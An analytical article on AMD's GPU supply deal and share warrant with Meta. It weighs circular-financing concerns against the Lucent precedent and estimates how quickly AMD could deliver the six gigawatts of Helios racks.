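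Nvidia's plan with OpenAI is the best-known example of circular financing. According to Bloomberg, quoted in Noah Smith's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025), Nvidia agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI to help it build data centres, and OpenAI committed to filling them with millions of Nvidia chips. Smith, an economist, wrote a month after the announcement that almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned deals of this kind.

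The table compares that plan, as first announced, with AMD's two warrants.

| | Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | AMD and Meta, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from chipmaker to customer | Up to $100 billion | None | None |
| Chips from chipmaker to customer | Millions | Up to 6 GW | Up to 6 GW |
| Shares | Nvidia gets a stake in OpenAI | OpenAI can earn AMD shares | Meta can earn AMD shares |
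| When the customer gets help | As Nvidia invests | After it buys GPUs and AMD's stock rises | After it buys GPUs and AMD's stock rises |
| Customer's own finances | Large losses | Large losses | Large profits |
| Chipmaker's loss if the customer fails | Its investment and later sales | Later sales | Later sales |

Meta has to pay for the first gigawatt itself, and it can do so from its operating cash flow. Its operations generated $97 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). That is more than five times the estimated $17.9 billion price of a gigawatt of standard Helios racks. OpenAI had no comparable cash flow when it signed almost the same terms.

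Meta could still fund later GPU purchases by selling AMD shares once it has earned them and met the other conditions. If the warrant's six tranches are equal, one would have fetched about $12 billion at the December 4 share price, or two-thirds of the estimated cost of the next gigawatt. The cash would come from investors buying the shares on the market, and AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution.

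The warrant is closer to a rebate than to a loan. Suppliers often charge their largest customers less. *The Chip-Tier Verdict* reports that Arista, which makes data-centre network switches, saw its gross margin fall from 63.7% to 61.9% in early 2026, mainly because it was selling more to big customers that get higher discounts. Such discounts are not usually considered circular financing. AMD's discount is much larger and its size depends on the stock market, but it also makes the product cheaper for the customer.

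When a supplier gives cash to a company that has little, the company may buy chips it could not otherwise have bought, which raises total spending on AI. A discount to a company that already has the money, such as Meta, may only change which chips it buys. Without the warrant, Meta might have ordered more from Nvidia or Google, or made more of its own chips. AMD's orders would then overstate how much customers want its products, but not how much computing Meta wants.

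AMD's revenue should already reflect part of this, because AMD has to deduct the warrant's original value but not any later rise. If the warrant is now worth much more to Meta than it was in February, reported sales still overstate Meta's net cost for the chips.

### How far the comparison with Lucent goes

The usual historical warning is Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s, new telecoms companies were building networks faster than they could pay for them, and Lucent lent them money to buy its products. By September 2000 it had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, who had used about $2 billion of it.

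One borrower was Winstar, a young company that sold internet and telephone connections through rooftop antennas. Lucent had agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. US courts later ordered Lucent to return $188 million it had collected from Winstar a few months before the bankruptcy. The courts found that Lucent had used its power over Winstar to make it buy equipment it did not yet need, so that Lucent could report more revenue.

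Lucent had to write off years of advances to its weaker customers. AMD would not face that loss if Meta stopped buying, because it has not lent Meta money for the GPUs. Unlike Winstar, Meta does not need its supplier's credit to survive. The Lucent comparison better fits chipmakers that put cash into loss-making AI developers, although even they mostly buy shares rather than lend.

AMD can't force Meta to buy anything beyond the first gigawatt, but the warrant could tempt Meta to buy GPUs before it needs them, which is a more awkward parallel with circular financing. Suppose that late in 2030 Meta has bought 5.5 gigawatts, AMD's stock is at $600, and Meta has met every other condition for the last of six equal tranches. That tranche would be worth $16 billion. The remaining half gigawatt would cost about $9 billion at today's estimated price, so Meta would come out ahead by ordering it even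 if it had no use for the racks. The undisclosed technical conditions may rule this out, for example by requiring Meta to put the GPUs into service. If they don't, the last part of Meta's order could be a poor measure of how much computing it needs.

Lucent's sales also fell because telecoms companies had built too much and stopped spending. Suppliers that had not lent to their customers would have lost those sales too. AMD faces the same risk if Meta cuts its spending, whether or not the deal counts as circular.

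### What changed in October 2026

In February, Meta's profits were an easy answer to the charge of circular financing, but by the third quarter its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that operations brought in $32.79 billion that quarter, while capital spending, including principal payments on finance leases, came to $34.91 billion. Market commentator Charlie Bilello, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026), pointed out that this was the first such quarter since Meta went public.

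Meta can easily cover a shortfall of $2.12 billion from its roughly $82 billion of cash and marketable securities, but its stock fell 7% the day after it published the results. In *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, Phillips (2026) took the drop as a sign that investors were tiring of data-centre spending. He argues that the AI boom now depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets".

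In May, Meta's managers showed the board three scenarios, all of which involved raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, EconoTimes reports from a company filing. To prepare, Meta created a class of non-voting shares, which can raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Meta told shareholders in its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) that entities belonging to the Zuckerberg family's organisations, which hold 56.1% of the votes, had already approved the change. It takes effect in January 2027.

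On October 26 Meta launched a $35 billion share sale, with $22.5 billion of common stock and $12.5 billion of preferred stock that later converts into common stock. dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026) reports that Meta then increased the common stock to $25 billion, bringing the total to $37.5 billion. The wider plan, which Meta put at up to $95 billion, includes as much as $60 billion of the new non-voting shares, to be sold gradually in 2027. Meta had not yet settled the terms of the non-voting share sale.

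Meta disclosed in its filing that three of its chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, were interested in buying up to $5 billion of its common stock between them. These indications were nonbinding, so any of the three could have bought less or nothing. A day later AMD pledged $1 billion and Nvidia $3 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*, infers that Broadcom would take the remaining $1 billion.

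Nvidia's pledge looks more like the deals critics describe, because it was part of a larger commercial package. Meta agreed to use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs and to buy more of its networking equipment, and Nvidia is to help make Meta's Muse models faster and cheaper to run. AMD announced its pledge together with the news that Helios was running at Meta, but did not raise the six-gigawatt maximum.

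### How much AMD's $1 billion matters

AMD's pledge is small on every useful comparison. The revenue figures in the table are the middle estimates from the earlier rack-price calculation.

| Compared with | Amount | AMD's $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Common stock in the October sale | $25 billion | 4% |
| Common and preferred stock together | $37.5 billion | 2.7% |
| Meta's full plan | Up to $95 billion | About 1% |
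| Meta's capital spending in the third quarter | $34.9 billion | 2.9% |
| AMD's revenue from the first gigawatt | $14.3 billion | 7% |
| AMD's revenue from all six gigawatts | $86 billion | 1.2% |

At its third-quarter rate, Meta spends $1 billion on buildings and equipment in less than three days. Even if Meta spent all the money from AMD on AMD's GPUs, that money would cover only about 7% of the cost of the first gigawatt, which Meta had committed to buy eight months earlier.

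Meta also had plenty of other buyers. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that investors asked for about five times as many common shares as Meta was selling, which implies orders of around $125 billion. Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect a popular sale, so that figure probably exaggerates demand. But if only a quarter of the orders from outside the chip industry were serious, they would still have covered the $25 billion. The chipmakers' public support might have encouraged some of those investors, especially as the three companies together were expected to take a fifth of the common stock, but it is hard to believe that Meta needed AMD's 4% to complete the sale.

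AMD is getting no special price on Meta's stock either. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) contrasts the suppliers' interest in buying Meta stock at the public price with Meta's warrant to buy AMD shares for one cent each. At $625 a share, AMD's $1 billion buys 1.6 million Meta shares, well under 0.1% of the company. As with AMD's planned investment in Anthropic, buying stock at a fair price does not amount to a discount on GPUs, and Meta needs outside money much less than Anthropic does.

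The way Meta sold the stock also delays the round trip. Meta used forward sale agreements, under which Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs supplied 40 million shares for investors to buy immediately, and Meta issues its own shares to the banks later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) reports that Meta expects about $24.9 billion, but only when the agreements settle, which must happen by November 19, 2027. AMD's money therefore could not have paid for the racks Meta was testing in October, though it might help pay for later ones.

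AMD may have invested to support an important customer. Bob Lang, who runs the options-trading service Explosive Options, told MarketWatch that chip companies "have a vested interest" in their biggest customers being able to raise money. Ryan Lee of the fund provider Direxion gave the same reason for not being surprised by the chipmakers' interest, and added that funding was becoming scarce for the largest data-centre builders, as computing power already was. Nvidia invested three times as much as AMD, which may also not have wanted to be the supplier that stayed out. These explanations make the investment look more like support for a customer than a scheme to manufacture sales.

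The outlook for the years ahead is less reassuring. Jensen Huang told CNBC in October that demand for capital was "much greater than the availability". The rating agency S&P expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and AI between 2025 and 2030, according to EconoTimes. If ordinary investors become less willing to fund that spending, Meta may ask its suppliers for more financial help. Suppliers that have already built capacity to fill Meta's orders will find it hard to refuse. Ralph Schackart, an analyst at William Blair, is more optimistic. He expects Meta's AI business to become profitable eventually and thinks the share sales give the company much more financial flexibility.

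### Which parts of the charge hold for Meta

Frost and colleagues describe a structure as circular when a firm both supplies another firm and invests in it. The February agreement does not fit, because AMD invested nothing in Meta. It would come closer if Meta exercised the warrant, since Meta would then own part of AMD while buying its products. AMD's $1 billion share purchase does fit, so the relationship can fairly be called circular from October. Even so, it would be unfair to say that AMD is paying for its own sales to Meta, because it has offered only about 1% of what it may eventually earn from them.

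The complaint about demand has more force because of the warrant. Meta's order is real, and Meta can pay for the part it has committed to. But it ordered knowing it might get a large part of the price back in AMD stock, and outsiders can't tell how many gigawatts it would want without that. AMD could make this easier to judge by publishing the tranche sizes and some of the technical conditions. ABI Research has recommended disclosing at least part of those conditions, mainly to reassure other customers.

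If AI spending fell, losses would spread from Meta to AMD, mostly because Meta would cancel planned purchases. If Meta's shares halved, AMD would lose $500 million on its investment. If Meta decided against a second gigawatt, AMD would lose about $14 billion of expected revenue and might be left with components it had already ordered. Its stake in Anthropic would probably be losing value at the same time. AMD's shareholders therefore do face the risk that critics describe, but most of it comes from AMD's dependence on a few very large customers and would exist even if AMD had never offered Meta its shares or bought any of Meta's.

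## How much has been delivered so far?

By early December 2026, Meta had installed its first Helios racks and was testing them. AMD has not published how many there are, but its financial results suggest that the first gigawatt is still far from complete. In February, AMD (2026) promised only that shipments for the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2026, so a small number of racks would meet that schedule. But it also wrote that the first deployment would use the GPU it was customising for Meta, and there is no public evidence that this chip has shipped.

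| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 24 | AMD schedules the first shipments to Meta for the second half of the year |
| July 23 | AMD launches Helios and announces that it is in production |
| Late July | Meta is already testing Helios through early access |
| Third quarter | AMD ships the MI455X in volume and sells its first Venice CPUs |
| October 27 | AMD announces that Meta has installed its first Helios systems and is testing them |
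| November 3 | Su names Meta among five customers with racks online |
| Fourth quarter | AMD expects Helios deployments to rise substantially |

### From early access to the first racks

When AMD launched Helios in July, engineers from both companies were already testing it together, according to AMD. AMD's launch announcement (2026) described the racks as "now in production". The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would start by the end of the third quarter.

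AMD appears to have kept to that date. On the November 3 earnings call, Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter, Kovar reports. She said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had quickly brought their first Helios racks online, but she didn't give chip or rack numbers for any of them.

AMD's October 27 release said that Meta had installed the first Helios systems and was testing them, with broader deployment to follow "in the near future", as Dina reports. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*, quotes a less exact phrase of Su's from the same release, "With Helios now running at Meta", which could suggest that the racks were already serving Meta's users. Helios can be both running and in testing, since a good test of a rack is to run a real model on it. A week later, Su told analysts that customers were running their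 latest models and workloads on Helios. But 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*, citing Reuters, still described Meta as testing initial systems.

AMD has also made progress on the CPU part of the agreement. It began selling Venice in the third quarter, and Su said early demand was stronger than for any previous EPYC generation. She showed a Verano processor at an Open Compute Project meeting on October 12. AMD has not published how many Venice chips Meta has received, and there is no sign that Verano has shipped.

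### Which chip is in Meta's racks?

The installed racks probably contain the standard MI455X. AMD wrote in July that Meta "plans to deploy" a custom Instinct GPU, and its October release said Meta "will deploy" it, just after describing the racks. This wording suggests that the custom GPU was not in those racks. Su's November remarks also suggest that the racks contain the MI455X, because she mentioned its volume shipments in the same sentence as the first racks at Meta and the other four customers.

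This evidence is not conclusive, because "will deploy" might mean large-scale deployment and Su was summarising five customers at once. But AMD has not announced a launch or a first shipment of the custom chip, and it would have had good reason to mention either in a release about its partnership with Meta.

Starting with standard racks would make sense because Meta can use them to check the power supply, cooling, networking and ROCm software before its custom chip arrives. Su expected at least 95% of the software work to carry over between the standard and custom chips. The custom chip could follow fairly soon, since Hu said it needed no new tape-out, but AMD would still have to assemble it in a different package, fit it to a modified circuit board and test it.

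In July, Ma and colleagues of SemiAnalysis urged Meta to drop the half-size design they had described. In October, AMD still expected Meta to deploy a custom GPU, so Meta had not switched entirely to the standard chip, though it may have changed the custom design in the meantime.

If the racks are standard ones, it is unclear whether they count towards the first gigawatt, because Meta's commitment covers "certain" Instinct products and the list is private. The third-quarter warrant charge doesn't show whether they count, because shipments to OpenAI, which is buying the standard chip, could account for most or all of it.

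### The forecast that Helios would be late

In February 2026, shortly before the Meta deal, SemiAnalysis forecast that manufacturing delays would limit the rack-scale MI455X to engineering samples and low volumes that year. It did not expect mass production or real use by customers until the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied that Helios was late and kept its target of the second half of 2026, which it repeated in the Meta announcement.

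The evidence so far favors AMD in this dispute. Customers were running models on Helios by early November, about half a year before SemiAnalysis expected it. Su said on the November call that the increase in Helios production was on schedule, according to a translated record on the finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%*, 2026).

SemiAnalysis may still prove partly right about volume. Su told analysts on the same call that production of Venice, the MI450 series and Helios was at an early stage. Meta was still testing, and HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were not due to begin shipping their Helios systems until the fourth quarter. "In volume" can mean thousands of chips or hundreds of thousands, and one gigawatt needs about 245,000 standard chips. AMD's fourth-quarter results, due in early 2027, will be a much better test.

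### What AMD's results show about Meta's order

AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% from a year earlier to $8.5 billion in the third quarter, or 64% of its total revenue. For the fourth quarter, it forecast total revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. The bottom of that range, about $16.5 billion, was above the average analyst estimate of $16.23 billion reported by 박.

Very little of this can be assigned to Meta. Data-centre revenue includes CPUs as well as GPUs, and server CPU sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled. The GPU revenue comes from at least five large customers, and some of it is from older chips. AMD doesn't publish its revenue from Meta, and even if it did, sales through authorised third parties would be hard to trace.

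The figures put a rough ceiling on deliveries. Data-centre revenue grew by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters. If the whole increase came from Helios and AMD earns $14.3 billion per gigawatt, the middle estimate from the earlier rack-price calculation, AMD would have delivered about 0.13 gigawatts across all customers. The true amount could be higher if Helios replaced sales of older GPUs, but much of the growth came from CPUs, which lowers the estimate.

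AMD expects its fourth-quarter data-centre AI revenue to exceed its server CPU revenue for the first time. If total revenue is $17 billion and AMD's other divisions stay at about $4.8 billion, data-centre revenue would be $12.2 billion. AI products would account for a little over half of that, or somewhat more than $6 billion. In the third quarter, they brought in less than half of the $8.5 billion in data-centre revenue. AI revenue for the two quarters together comes to around $10 billion, enough for about 0.7 gigawatts even if all of it were for Helios.

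AMD is very unlikely to finish shipping Meta's first gigawatt in 2026. To do so, it would have to send Meta almost every AI chip it sold in the second half of the year, at an unusually low price, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle were also installing racks.

AMD expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, server revenue to double, and data centres to provide more than 80% of sales. Ninety days earlier, it had expected server revenue to grow by over 70%. Su attributed the higher forecast to customers expanding their plans and AMD securing more supply, according to 东方财富网.

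An analyst on the call referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027, and by Kovar's account Su did not dispute the figure. It fits the revenue forecast reasonably well. Assuming first-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, AMD would take in around $52 billion in 2026 and at least $93 billion in 2027. Three gigawatts would account for about $43 billion of the 2027 total, leaving about $50 billion or more for CPUs and other products.

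Meta's share of the 3 gigawatts is unknown. The first gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta total 3 gigawatts, minus whatever AMD ships in 2026, and Microsoft, Oracle and others also need racks. Meta could plausibly receive most of its first gigawatt during 2027, which at $14.3 billion would be about 15% of AMD's revenue that year. A second gigawatt looks more likely in 2028 or later.

### Has Meta earned any AMD shares?

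International Business Times reported that no shares had vested as of September 26. That is still AMD's latest count, and the next is likely to come with its annual report in early 2027.

That report will probably show zero again. The first tranche requires a full gigawatt of shipments, so based on the revenue estimates above, it is unlikely to vest before 2027 and could easily take until late that year.

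AMD's share price is less of an obstacle for now, because it has more than doubled since the deal and the first tranche's threshold is presumably well below the final one.

### What limits delivery

The chips are the earliest constraint. TSMC makes them on silicon wafers, which take months to pass through the factory, so AMD has to order long before a customer takes delivery. Su visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, according to *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026). She said afterwards that AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year, and that it had secured wafers, substrates (the small, dense circuit boards underneath chips), packaging and memory for the growth it expected.

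Advanced packaging, the step that joins the chiplets and memory stacks into one GPU, is difficult because one bad connection can ruin all the expensive parts in the package. An MI455X has about two dozen pieces. If each had a hypothetical 1% chance of spoiling the package, about one GPU in five would fail. A chip with half as many pieces would fail about one time in nine, so Meta's reported design should be easier to assemble, although AMD would have to make more of them to fill a gigawatt.

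The smaller chip would also ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. By the earlier estimate, a gigawatt of half-size GPUs needs about 45% less of it than a gigawatt of the standard ones that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered. Ma and colleagues otherwise consider the design a mistake.

AMD increased its inventory to $11.5 billion in the third quarter, mainly to prepare for data-centre orders. This stock should help it deliver quickly.

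Finished racks also need data centres that can house them. Schneider Electric and AMD have published a design for data centres that house 246-kilowatt Helios racks, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. A rack that arrives before the building is ready must be stored, although AMD may still be able to count it as shipped.

Su told analysts that AMD had planned the 2027 increase jointly with its customers and had good visibility into land, power and buildings. "We know where the GPUs are going," she said. An analyst had also asked whether customers would have the financing, but the part of her answer that Kovar quotes doesn't address that. Meta raised a lot of money in October, so financing is probably a smaller problem for its first gigawatt than for some other customers' orders.

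Meta has a use for more computing power. 孙 reports that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first month and a half, and that Zuckerberg said Meta had not launched it worldwide partly because it needs so much computing power. Meta planned to nearly double its total capacity in 2026. It also expects to cut the computing cost of each unit of service to less than a tenth of its current level within a year, partly through more efficient models. If it succeeds, it could serve many more people with the racks it has, and the case for a second gigawatt from AMD would depend on how quickly demand grows.

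### How fast would AMD have to deliver?

Meta has until February 23, 2031 to earn the full warrant, a little over four years and two months from early December 2026. If the racks delivered so far are negligible, AMD would have to supply an average of 1.4 gigawatts a year to reach six gigawatts by then. At 3,400 racks per gigawatt, that is about 4,800 racks a year, or 13 a day.

Deliveries are starting slowly, so later ones would have to be faster than the average. The table shows how fast AMD would have to supply the other five gigawatts, depending on when it finishes the first.

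| First gigawatt complete | Time left on the warrant | Pace needed for the other five |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | 3.7 years | 1.4 GW a year |
| End of 2027 | 3.1 years | 1.6 GW a year |
| End of June 2028 | 2.7 years | 1.9 GW a year |
| End of 2028 | 2.1 years | 2.3 GW a year |

If only delivered GPUs count as purchases, a one-year delay in the first gigawatt, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028, would mean the remaining gigawatts had to be delivered almost 50% faster.

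AMD plans about 3 gigawatts of output in 2027, so it could supply Meta with 1.6 gigawatts a year, but that would take more than half of the total. OpenAI would need almost as much to earn its own warrant. Together, the two companies could use up AMD's planned 2027 output every year, leaving nothing for Anthropic, Microsoft or Oracle. For both warrants to vest in full, AMD would have to expand well beyond 3 gigawatts a year from 2028, and both customers would have to keep ordering.
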